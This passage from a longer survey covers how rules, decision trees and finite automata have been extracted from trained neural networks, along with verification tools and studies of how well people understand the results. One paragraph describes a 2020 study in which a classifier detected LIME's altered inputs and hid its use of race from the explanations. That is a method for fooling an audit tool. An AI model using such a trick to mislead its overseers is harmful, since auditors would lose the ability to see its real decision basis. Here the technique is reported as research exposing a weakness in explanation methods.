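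The first question is easier for a biologist. Its 13 conditions include the absence of TAG, TAA and TGA, the three codons that normally mark where a cell stops building a protein. A stretch that codes for part of a protein should contain none of them in its reading frame. But only 11 of the 13 conditions have to hold, so a stretch with one or two of these codons can still pass. The tree alone does not show whether the network makes the same mistake or TREPAN introduced it. To find out, someone would have to test the network on such a stretch.

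Neither work tested whether people understood the trees. Craven used size as a proxy for how easy a tree was to understand, arguing that simpler descriptions are easier to grasp if other things are equal. But when he compared trees that had long M-of-N questions with trees whose questions each tested a single condition, the trees differed in more than size.

### Currencies and elevators

Researchers who train their own network to test a rule-extraction method may choose one that suits the method. Craven therefore also tested his method on two networks that other people had built for their own purposes.

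Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained one of them to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. It had 69 inputs, of which 20 remained after pruning, and 15 hidden units. TREPAN had to describe only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. The test period covered 216 trading days:

| Method | Accuracy | Days right, out of 216 | Questions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
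| Network | 61.6% | 133 | – |
| TREPAN tree | 60.6% | 131 | 5 |
| Improved ID2-of-3, all inputs | 59.3% | 128 | 78 |
| C4.5, all inputs | 52.8% | 114 | 103 |
| Repeat yesterday's direction | 52.8% | 114 | – |

In the thesis, TREPAN's tree was right on two fewer days than the network and three more than the best ordinary tree, but none of the differences was significant at the 5 per cent level. The abstract of a later article, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, makes a stronger claim than these results support, that the tree "equals the network" in accuracy and ordinary trees do not match it. The tree's clear advantage was its size, with 5 questions and 14 conditions, compared with 78 questions and 303 conditions for its closest competitor.

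The tree agreed with the network on only about 80 per cent of days, despite their similar accuracy. Nearly all of that agreement came from the tree's first question. Craven explains that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny change turns a predicted rise into a fall. He simulated trading on both sets of predictions, and the profits followed similar curves. This supports his explanation indirectly, because profits depend on how the market moved as well as on the strength of the network's predictions.

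The other network, by Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, provides better evidence for the same explanation. It controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and estimated the long-term value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing. A tree with four questions chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, depending on the traffic. In most of the situations where they differed, the network's estimates for the two actions were about equal.

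But Craven collected these situations while the network was in control. If the tree ran the elevators, it would sometimes stop at a different floor than the network would, which could lead to situations that rarely arose under the network. High agreement in the collected situations therefore does not show that the tree could safely replace the network.

### Inputs that could not occur

TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose two features are each true half the time and always equal each other. Half of the inputs TREPAN generates will then be impossible. With ten such pairs, only one in 1,024 will be possible. The network still produces an output for each impossible input, and TREPAN may use its limited number of queries to describe those outputs.

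The better version of the method partly corrects for this. It re-estimates the frequencies at each leaf from the training examples that reach it, if the new frequencies differ significantly from those further up the tree. Once the tree has tested one feature of a pair, the new estimate reflects the other. In Craven's six classification problems, however, this correction made almost no difference to fidelity.

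Invented inputs lowered fidelity on one task, diagnosing faults in local telephone lines, where engineers knew of many links between the features. TREPAN's trees had a fidelity of 89.3 per cent with invented inputs, but over 95 per cent when Craven let it use only the real training examples. Invented inputs clearly helped with heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, so they are useful as long as they resemble the real data closely enough. Craven suggested building knowledge of the links into the program that generates the inputs.

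High average fidelity can also hide a serious error in a rare group. Suppose pregnant women make up 0.5 per cent of pneumonia patients and the tree disagrees with the network about all of them. If they have a leaf to themselves, its score is 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. A leaf with 30 per cent of the patients and a fidelity of 97 per cent scores 0.009, so TREPAN splits that leaf first and may reach its size limit before it splits the pregnant women's leaf. If the tree matched the network for all other patients, its fidelity would be 99.5 per cent. A hospital that relied on this figure could miss the kind of fault that worried the pneumonia researchers.

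### Explaining one prediction at a time

TREPAN's tree is a *surrogate model*, a simple model that someone trains to imitate a complicated one. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made surrogates popular with LIME, which imitates a model only in the neighbourhood of a single input. For a sentence, LIME deletes random words many times and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum g to the model's outputs f by minimising

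Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered inputs and π(z) is larger for those that are closer to the original. It also limits how many words g can use. The weights in g are the explanation.

Exclusive-or shows how much this depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME is used to explain why the output is 0 for the input (1,1). It tries all four input combinations and halves the weight π for each input switched off. The best fit is g = 0.89 − 0.33·x1 − 0.33·x2. Each input seems to push the output down, which makes sense because switching off either one alone changes the output to 1. If all four combinations have the same weight, the best fit for the same network is g = 0.5, and neither input seems to matter.

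LIME can expose faults like ALVINN's reliance on grass. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not, and showed its predictions to 27 students. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The researchers had introduced the fault deliberately, as Pomerleau had in his sensitivity tests.

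In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Singh, showed how to exploit unrealistic inputs to mislead LIME. They built a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race, but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked like one of LIME's altered versions. LIME's explanations were based on the classifier's answers to those altered versions, so they pointed to the harmless feature even though race decided every real case.

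A surrogate can also fail on real inputs that differ from the ones used to build it. In 2024 Dan Friedman and colleagues simplified small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The simplified versions matched the originals on data like the training data, but matched them less closely on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested in unfamiliar ways.

Tests from 2025 suggest that surrogates for large language models are useful but far from complete. Landon Butler and colleagues removed random words from texts, fitted groups of decision trees to a language model's outputs for those texts, and used the trees to find words that jointly affect the output. Their method, ProxySPEX, reproduced the outputs about 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score each word separately. Exclusive-or would lead one to expect this, because its output depends on the combination of inputs.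 But texts with missing words are not normal texts, so the problem of unrealistic inputs remains. The substitute model that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace circuits also shows how hard it is to imitate a whole language model.

### Proving a rule by contradiction

TREPAN can miss an exception that falls between the inputs it tries, no matter how many it tries. Validity interval analysis covers all the inputs in a range at once. It gives each unit an interval containing every activation the unit can have for those inputs, rather than a single activation.

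Suppose a network has a single logistic unit with the output sigmoid(2x1 − 3x2), where sigmoid is the logistic function, and that x1 lies between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.2. The total input is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, because x2 has a negative weight. It is therefore at least 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1 and at most 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2. Since the logistic function always rises, the output lies between sigmoid(1) and sigmoid(2), or about 0.73 and 0.88. If an output above 0.5 means "yes", the network answers "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

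Gallant's earlier test also passed intervals forwards. Thrun added a backward pass, which makes it possible to prove a rule by contradiction. To prove "if x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at most 0.2, then yes", we assume that some input in this range produces an output of 0.5 or less. The output unit's total input must then be 0 or less, so 3x2 is at least 2x1. Since x1 is at least 0.8, x2 must be at least 0.53. But x2 is at most 0.2, so no such input exists and the rule is true.

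The backward pass can narrow the search even when no contradiction appears. If x1 can be anything from 0 to 1 and x2 is still at most 0.2, an output of 0.5 or less requires 2x1 to be at most 0.6. Any exception must therefore have an x1 of 0.3 or less, which proves the rule for all larger values of x1.

In a layer with many units, each unit's interval places two linear limits on the activations in the layer below. Thrun uses *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, to find the smallest and largest activations that satisfy all these limits. The procedure moves back and forth through the layers. The intervals never grow, and if one becomes empty, the assumption was false.

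This can prove rules that Gallant's test rejects. In the earlier example, two hidden units had the activations x and 1 − x, and the output fired if their sum exceeded 0.5. Suppose the output does not fire. Then each activation is at most 0.5. The first activation gives x ≤ 0.5 and the second gives x ≥ 0.5, so x is exactly 0.5. But then the sum is 1 and the output fires, which contradicts the assumption.

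The analysis only checks rules, so candidate rules have to come from elsewhere. Thrun describes two main ways to generate them. One starts with a rule that covers a single example and gradually widens its ranges for as long as the proof succeeds. The other starts with the rule "every input belongs to this class" and splits the range whenever the proof fails. He also suggests taking candidate rules from a decision tree. A researcher could therefore take rules from a tree like TREPAN's and use interval analysis to find out which hold without exception.

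### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The network had five hidden units and had learned from 8,192 examples. A position counted as safe if the tip was not below the surface of the table the arm stood on.

One search began with joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees. It removed eight of the ten upper and lower limits on the five angles, leaving the rule that a position is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1 per cent of all joint positions.

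Most rules covered far less:

| Rules extracted | Average share covered by each rule | Share covered by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that as few as 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average, which does not fit these figures.) The rules describe flat-sided boxes, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Boxes fill the middle of each region quickly, but ever smaller ones are needed near the boundary, and no finite number can fill the space completely. The gaps are therefore where the rules would be most useful, because an operator can usually tell that an arm high above the table is safe and needs help mainly when the arm is close to the table.

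Each rule has perfect fidelity within its range, which is not true of any tree from TREPAN. But the proof shows only that the network predicts a safe position, and the network is an approximation of the arm. The rules also cover only the tip, so another part of the arm could still hit something. Thrun doubted that every network could be turned into a compact set of accurate rules, and wrote that neural networks may be "their own best description".

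### When a true rule goes unproved

Validity interval analysis never accepts a false rule if the arithmetic is exact, but it can fail to prove a true one. Like Gallant's test, it does not track how the units depend on each other.

Suppose three hidden units have activations x1, x2 and 2 − x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the output fires if the activations sum to more than 1.5. The sum is always 2, so the output always fires. To prove this by contradiction, the analysis starts by assuming that the sum is at most 1.5. The third activation is then at most 1.5, so x1 + x2 is at least 0.5. But x1 and x2 can each still take any value from 0 to 1, so the intervals remain 0 to 1 for the first two units and 0 to 1.5 for the third, and further passes do not shrink them. These intervals allow all three activations to be 0, although no input produces that combination. The analysis therefore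 finds no contradiction and fails to prove that the output always fires.

In a deeper network, each layer works with the intervals from the previous layer, so looseness in the intervals can build up. Thrun described the result as an "overly careful refinement of intervals" and suggested analysing several layers together, though this makes the optimisation problem harder.

Another remedy is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. If x1 and x2 each vary by no more than 0.2, simple forward intervals show that the sum of the three activations is at least 1.6, which is enough to prove the rule for that range. Dividing both inputs into five parts gives 25 small squares, and an easy proof for each square establishes the whole rule. But dividing ten inputs the same way would give 5^10 boxes, or nearly ten million.

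### Neural network verification

Since about 2017, a field called *neural network verification* has developed to address problems of this kind. Its tools are designed to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region. Many of the networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

An early success was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm that Thrun had used for linear programming. They applied it to 45 experimental networks for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 hidden units. The researchers proved several properties, including limits on a network's scores when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They also found an input that violated another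 property.

Later tools can store a unit's upper and lower limits as formulas in the inputs, which keeps more information than plain intervals do. In the example with three hidden units, such a tool would add x1, x2 and 2 − x1 − x2, and the inputs would cancel to leave 2. Because ReLU units are nonlinear, the limits are usually still approximate. When they are too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, often by whether a particular unit is on or off, and keeps working on the cases it has not yet proved. Exact checking can still take exponential time.

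One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024 and can handle some image networks with millions of weights, far larger than Thrun's network with five hidden units. However, these tools usually prove only that a classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular image changes slightly. Nobody has proved comparably strong guarantees for the general behaviour of language models with billions of weights.

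Engineers can also train a network to keep its intervals narrow, as Sven Gowal and colleagues did in 2018 by including the intervals in the training error. On a standard set of small colour photographs, they could prove that the network would classify about a third of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. But the network classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks were right on more than 95 per cent. These networks are easier to verify for the same reason that Leandro's were easier to read, and they have a similar drawback.

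A proof also depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that fooled networks that had passed a verifier's safety check. This was possible because the proof did not account for small rounding errors in the network's calculations.

Finally, someone has to state the property in terms of the inputs. This was possible for the collision networks because their inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and a range of these values describes a situation a pilot would recognise. ALVINN's inputs were 960 pixels. An engineer could have used a verifier to check whether the steering changes when certain pixels become brighter, but could not have expressed "the road crosses a bridge" as a list of pixel ranges.

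## How were state machines recovered from recurrent networks?

The networks described so far process each input separately. NETtalk, for example, received seven letters at a time and kept nothing from the previous seven. A *recurrent network* feeds its *state*, the activations of its hidden units, back in along with the next input, so its output can depend on everything it has received. Its input can be a string of any length, so rules about a fixed list of inputs do not suit it. Researchers instead tried to describe it as a *finite automaton*, a list of states with a transition from each state to a next state for every possible symbol.

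This automaton checks whether a string has an even number of 1s:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

The machine starts in Even and accepts a string if it ends in Even. For 1101 it moves to Odd, Even, Even and then Odd, so it rejects the string.

A recurrent network with one hidden unit can nearly track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Suppose the unit's activation s starts at 0, and a value below 0.5 means "even". After a 0, the new activation is sigmoid(3s − 1.45), and after a 1 it is sigmoid(1.55 − 3s). The string 1 gives 0.82, or "odd", and 11 gives 0.28, or "even". But on a string of 0s, the activation rises with each step: 0.19, 0.29, 0.36, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51. After eight 0s the network's output is "odd", although the string contains no 1s.

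### Clusters that matched a grammar

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989), Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Every letter appears on two arrows and is followed by different letters after each, so the network could not predict the next letter well from the current letter alone.

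After 60,000 training strings, the network was tested on 70,000 random ones, of which about 210 were grammatical. It accepted every grammatical string and rejected the rest. It also predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

Cleeremans and colleagues then clustered the hidden activations, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done for NETtalk, and found that the groups matched the nodes of the grammar. Within each group, however, the activations still varied with the preceding letters, whereas an automaton's state keeps no record of how it was reached. The match also depended on the network having no spare hidden units, since networks with more than they needed could pass the same tests without forming such clear groups.

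A further experiment showed that a network's state may leave out information needed later. In a new grammar, the last letter depended on the first, but the letters in between did not. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units could not tell which last letter was correct. When the first letter slightly changed the probabilities of the letters in between, another network chose the correct last letter 66.9 per cent of the time, though its accuracy fell to chance when seven letters intervened. Because the networks were trained to predict the next letter, they tended to lose information that did not help with that prediction at each step.

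In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, who had introduced this type of network, trained one on a less artificial task, predicting the next word in simple sentences. According to Jacobsson's *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), the network had 150 state units, and its activations grouped words by class and meaning. They separated nouns from verbs, for example, and people from objects, though the training data had no such labels. Elman pointed out that clustering loses the order of events, so it shows which states are similar but not how the network moves from one to another.

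### Dividing the state space into cells

In the early 1990s Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues recovered the transitions as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal parts. With N units this makes q^N cells.
2. Start from the network's initial state and feed it every possible symbol. Record which cell each symbol leads to.
3. Whenever the search reaches a new cell, continue from the first state found there. Stop when no new cells appear.
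4. Merge cells that are equivalent, meaning that no further string of symbols would lead them to different answers.

With four cells, A (0 to 0.25), B (0.25 to 0.5), C (0.5 to 0.75) and D (0.75 to 1), the search through the one-unit network above goes as follows:

| Cell | First activation found | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.19, in A | 0.82, in D | Even |
| D | 0.82 | 0.74, in C | 0.28, in B | Odd |
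| C | 0.74 | 0.68, in C | 0.34, in B | Odd |
| B | 0.28 | 0.35, in B | 0.67, in C | Even |

Cells A and B give the same answer. A 1 takes either of them to an "odd" cell and a 0 takes either to an "even" one, so A and B can merge, and so can C and D. The result is the two-state automaton, which is correct for strings of any length, although the network fails on eight 0s.

The extracted machine is more accurate than the network because step 3 ignores most of what happens inside a cell. A 0 takes the activation from 0.28 to 0.35, which is still in B, so the search records a loop and does not follow the further 0s that would push the activation past 0.5. With 50 cells, the search follows the activation past 0.5, and the resulting machine is more faithful to the network but less accurate, because it makes the same mistake.

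Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the method on a randomly generated automaton that they had not looked at. They trained four networks on its first 1,000 strings of 0s and 1s in alphabetical order, and three learned them. All four were *second-order* networks, in which each symbol selects its own set of weights, as in the one-unit example.

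Different values of q produced different machines, many of them very large. Giles and colleagues chose a small, ten-state machine that kept reappearing, and it turned out to be the automaton that had generated the strings. One network produced it at three values of q and another at one. The networks usually made errors on less than 1 per cent of all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted machine made none.

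They also extracted machines while a network with four hidden units was still learning to reject strings with too many 0s in a row. The number of states rose at first and then fell to four, the correct number, whatever the value of q. (They describe the forbidden pattern as more than three 0s in a row, but an automaton for that needs five states. Four are enough to forbid three in a row.)

This last grammar is one of seven that Masaru Tomita published in 1982 and that became the standard test. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted automata from networks trained on small languages of 0s and 1s. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the Tomita grammars and again found that the extracted rules sometimes did better than the networks.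 But small automata had generated all these languages. Grouping a network's states into a few cells corrects its errors only if the correct automaton needs just a few states, which nobody can assume for English.

### Kolen's "fool's gold"

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), John Kolen argued that the extracted machines could be an illusion. He used the standard definition from automata theory, in which two conditions of a system are the same state only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two activations in the same small cell may not meet this definition.

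Kolen's first argument concerns systems in which small differences grow. One example doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part. If two numbers start 0.001 apart, they are 0.256 apart after eight steps. Halving the width of the cells delays the separation by only one step, so no division is fine enough to give each cell a single successor. Kolen built a three-unit recurrent network that behaved this way. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, and by the seventh step they no longer all gave the same output.

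Kolen's example proves that the method can fail, but not that it usually does. He specified his network's equation directly instead of training it, and he gave it no input symbols. Training on a grammar favors networks that keep their states distinct.

His second argument is that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. Suppose an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and writes r or l at regular intervals, depending on which half of the wheel the dot is in. Each turn produces a run of r's and a run of l's of nearly equal length. No finite automaton can recognize the language of all such sequences, from wheels of every speed, because checking that the runs match requires counting without limit. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions, there are three runs to match, and the language belongs to a still more complex class.

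This argument is weaker against extraction from a single network. The complexity comes from combining wheels of every speed. A wheel that turns exactly once every ten observations repeats the same ten letters, and an automaton with ten states can produce that sequence. The task also limits the observer's freedom, since "accept" and "reject" have fixed meanings for a network that recognises strings.

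Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design an automaton when the engineer discards the network afterwards, but he objected to treating the automaton as an explanation of the network. The experiments by Giles and colleagues are good evidence that extraction works for design. When the goal is explanation, it is a drawback if the automaton corrects the network's errors, because the two then behave differently.

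### When the states stay put

One reply was to work out when a network's states are stable. With a weight of 3 in the one-unit network, a long enough run of 0s brings both "even" and "odd" activations to 0.55. If the weight becomes 8 and the constants become −3.95 and 4.05, a long run of 0s leaves an "even" activation near 0.02 and an "odd" one near 0.98. Small differences now shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step, and the activation never drifts across 0.5.

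In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) attributed the poor performance of trained networks on long strings to this kind of instability. They proved that suitable weights can make a network behave exactly like a given automaton on strings of any length. In the same year, Mike Casey proved that if a network keeps performing an automaton's task despite small random disturbances at every step, its states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the automaton's states. A fine enough division of the network's states can therefore recover the automaton. This answers Kolen's first argument only for networks that tolerate such disturbances, and good results on short strings do not establish that a network does.

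Others made the states discrete during training. Das and Mozer treated the activations as a few true states blurred by noise, and trained a network called DOLCE to restore the true state at each step. An earlier method of this kind used step functions. Kolen replied to it that efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed.

Some networks succeed because they don't have a finite list of states. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learn languages no finite automaton can recognise. In a simple version, a unit starts at 1, halves its activation for each a and doubles it for each b. It returns to 1 after aaabbb because the numbers of a's and b's match. If the unit's range of activations were divided into a finite set of cells, two different counts would eventually fall in the same cell.

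### Jacobsson's review of the methods

Henrik Jacobsson reviewed the field in 2005 and included the review, almost unchanged, in his 2006 thesis. He found that the method of Giles and colleagues was the earliest and the most widely used. Nearly all later papers cited it, but they often didn't cite one another, and he thought some groups had developed similar methods independently.

The method's main practical weakness was the number of cells. Dividing the range of each of ten hidden units into three parts gives 59,049 cells, though a network visits only some of them. Several groups therefore placed regions where the activations clustered. Others recorded the network's states as it processed real strings, instead of trying every symbol from every cell. These records can show that two states in one region lead to different regions on the same symbol, a conflict that the search in step 3 does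 not detect. One group resolved such conflicts by keeping the more frequent transition, which makes the automaton simpler but discards rare behaviour.

Jacobsson also suspected that the choice of problems had shaped the research. Much of the early work used strings generated by automata, which may have encouraged researchers to look for the same automata inside the networks. His own method, CrySSMEx, refines an initially coarse description and allows probabilistic transitions where the next state is uncertain. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied it to a network trained to predict language. Because CrySSMEx divides states by their behaviour as well as their position, it partly meets Kolen's definition of a state.

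### Learning the automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether a string belongs to the language, and an *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the reply must include a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

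The network can answer membership queries directly, much as TREPAN used a network's answers to build a tree. In the parity example, the network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so L\* needs at least two states. The strings 0 and 11 behave like the empty string, and 10 behaves like 1, so L\* proposes the two-state automaton.

Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second model by dividing the network's state space, coarsely at first. When this model and the proposed automaton disagree about a string, the researchers run the string through the network to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the second model is wrong, they divide its regions further. The process ends when the two models agree or time runs out.

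So the observer no longer has to choose a single value of q in advance. But the two models can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. If the second model started with the four cells used earlier, it would agree with the two-state automaton on every string, and the process would end without finding the failure on eight 0s.

The method did find such faults on a more realistic task. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all its training and test strings correctly, but extraction found invalid addresses that the network accepted.

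Later comparisons have not settled on a best method. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, started with a separate state for each string prefix and then merged similar states. They recovered faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars, and extraction worked better if training continued after the network had already learned its language. This may be because further training often enlarges the weights, making the network more stable.

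Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained 3,600 networks. They extracted 18,000 automata from them by dividing the state space and another 3,600 with L\*. The two approaches did about equally well for well-trained networks on the Tomita grammars. For partly trained networks, L\* sometimes produced automata with more than 100 states for languages that need three or four. Such an automaton might accurately represent a network that learned its language badly, so a large number of states doesn't by itself show that the extraction failed.

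### State tracking in newer sequence models

Most current language models are transformers, which can look back at the whole text and do not have to compress it into one fixed-size state. Researchers can still test whether such a model behaves as if it had states. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the turns of taxi rides in New York. They tested whether the models allowed the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same intersection, as Kolen's definition of a state requires. The models almost always produced a legal next turn but often failed this test.

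Parity is still a useful test for newer recurrent networks. Some of these update their state by multiplying it by numbers between 0 and 1, which can shrink a value but never reverse its sign. In a paper presented in 2025, Riccardo Grazzi, Julien Siems and colleagues proved that this prevents such networks from tracking parity in strings of arbitrary length. Allowing numbers down to −1 removes this limitation, because the state can then change sign each time the network reads a 1.

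Also in 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas studied how transformers keep track of objects that repeatedly change places. The models combined moves in groups, and some first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, which ruled out half of the possible answers. An automaton that updates the arrangement after every move could give the same final arrangements, but its steps would not describe how these models reached them.

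## How good were the extracted explanations, and why did the methods not scale?

By the mid-1990s, researchers had so many ways to extract rules that comparing them was difficult. Each group tested its own method on its own networks and reported whichever of fidelity, accuracy and size it considered important. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues published a survey with a common scheme for comparing methods that later reviews still build on.

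### Sorting the methods

The scheme describes each method by the kind of rules it produces, how much it uses the inside of the network (which the survey calls *translucency*), whether it needs a special kind of network or training, how good its rules are, and how quickly its computing time grows. The terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" describe a method's translucency. One eclectic method, DEDEC, uses the weights to rank the inputs so the search for rules can focus on the important ones.

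Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the scheme to recurrent networks and to explanations other than rules. They also called for a consistent theory to replace the scattered experiments. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports that they added a fourth class, *compositional* methods, mainly for programs that extract automata. These programs look inside the network, but they divide up the state of the whole hidden layer instead of writing a rule for each unit.

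| Method | Description it produces | Class | Special network or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | If-then rules | Decompositional | No |
| MofN | M-of-N rules | Decompositional | Yes |
| TREPAN | Decision tree | Pedagogical | No |
| Validity interval analysis | If-then rules with ranges | Disputed | No |
| Dividing the state space | Finite automaton | Compositional | Needs a recurrent network |

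Validity interval analysis is hard to classify because it propagates intervals through the weights of every layer but produces rules that mention only inputs and outputs. Zhou lists it as pedagogical, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as eclectic. The classes are still useful for telling whether a method needs access to the weights, but someone without that access should check the requirements of each method.

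### Four measures of quality

The survey's criteria for rules are accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Researchers have defined consistency differently. Zhou calls rules consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, a later chapter by the survey's three authors, instead calls a method consistent if repeated runs on the same trained network produce the same rules.

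Suppose two training sessions produce networks that disagree on 6 per cent of the test examples. A method with no random steps that copied each network perfectly would be consistent by the chapter's definition but not by Zhou's, because its two sets of rules would also disagree on 6 per cent of the examples. Perfect fidelity therefore rules out consistency by Zhou's definition unless training always leads to the same answers.

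The chapter says that getting the best result on every criterion at once may be impossible, or even undesirable. For systems that monitor patients or make diagnoses, it puts accuracy and fidelity ahead of comprehensibility. This seems right if a computer will check the rules. But if a doctor has to check them, long, faithful rules may be no more useful than the network's weights. The chapter also warns that an explanation with hundreds of conditions per rule is not transparent.

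Matching a network more closely can take many more rules, even when its boundary is simple. Suppose a network answers "yes" when x1 + x2 is above 1, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rules that test each input separately can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so they have to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. We can cut x1 into n equal strips and write one rule for each, such as "if x1 is between 0.2 and 0.4 and x2 is above 0.7, then yes". Each rule is wrong on two small triangles in its strip, and the total area of these triangles across all n strips is 1/(4n).

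| Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 99% |
| 250 | 99.9% |

Reducing the remaining disagreement tenfold takes ten times as many rules. A single *oblique rule*, which can compare a weighted sum with a threshold, describes this network exactly. The number of rules needed for a given fidelity therefore depends on the kinds of conditions they can use. But rules that use enough weighted sums end up restating the network.

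### Using a network or explaining it

Zhou found a conflict between fidelity and accuracy while working on a method that he and two colleagues had published in 2003. One group of settings produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced the reverse. He wanted to know which settings to recommend.

When a network gets a test example wrong, the extracted rules can get it right only by disagreeing with the network, which lowers their fidelity. If the network is right on 90 of 100 examples, rules that copy it perfectly are also 90 per cent accurate. Rules that are 94 per cent accurate must differ from the network on at least 4 examples, so their fidelity is at most 96 per cent.

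Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on examples that the network gets wrong. Where the network is right and the rules are wrong, correcting the rules improves both. Most of the disagreements in TREPAN's promoter experiment were of this kind, so the low fidelity there was mostly a defect in the extracted explanation.

Zhou's solution was to separate two purposes for extracting rules. In *rule extraction using neural networks*, the network is a tool for obtaining an accurate, readable model. People then use the rules in place of the network, so fidelity to it is irrelevant. In *rule extraction for neural networks*, people want to know how the network behaves, so fidelity is essential. The rules' own accuracy does not matter in this case, and it is even undesirable for them to be more accurate than the network.

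This clarifies much of the early literature. Zhou cites six papers in which the extracted rules generalised better than the networks they came from, which helps someone who will use the rules. But a hospital that keeps the network in service needs to know where the network fails, and MofN's rules, for example, did not reproduce most of the errors the promoter networks made. Zhou's main claim about the field is more debatable. He thinks its principal goal is to obtain accurate and readable models, with understanding the network second. That ordering suits data analysis better than it suits a system like ALVINN, where the network itself drives the vehicle.

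### Did people understand the rules?

Early researchers seldom asked people whether they understood the extracted explanations. Under the 1995 scheme, researchers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule, and Craven measured trees in much the same way. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still defined comprehensibility by size in 2023. Counting is easy and repeatable, but it is useful only to the extent that people find smaller descriptions easier to understand.

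In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested how well 51 business students with no experience of such models could use decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table is a grid that lists the possible combinations of conditions and the answer for each. The students classified cases, answered questions about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and most students preferred them. Larger models led to more errors, slower answers and lower confidence.

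The results partly support judging a rule set by its number of rules, since size mattered. But format also mattered, and a count of rules doesn't reflect it. A researcher might make an extracted rule set easier to use by printing it as a table, without removing any conditions.

Later experiments found other factors that a simple count misses. Rok Piltaver and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. How far down the tree a person had to read to answer a question mattered most, so a large tree can be easy to use if most cases end near the top. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues (2020) analysed about 3,000 judgements of pairs of rules, collected online, and found that people did not generally consider the shorter rule more plausible and sometimes preferred the longer one.

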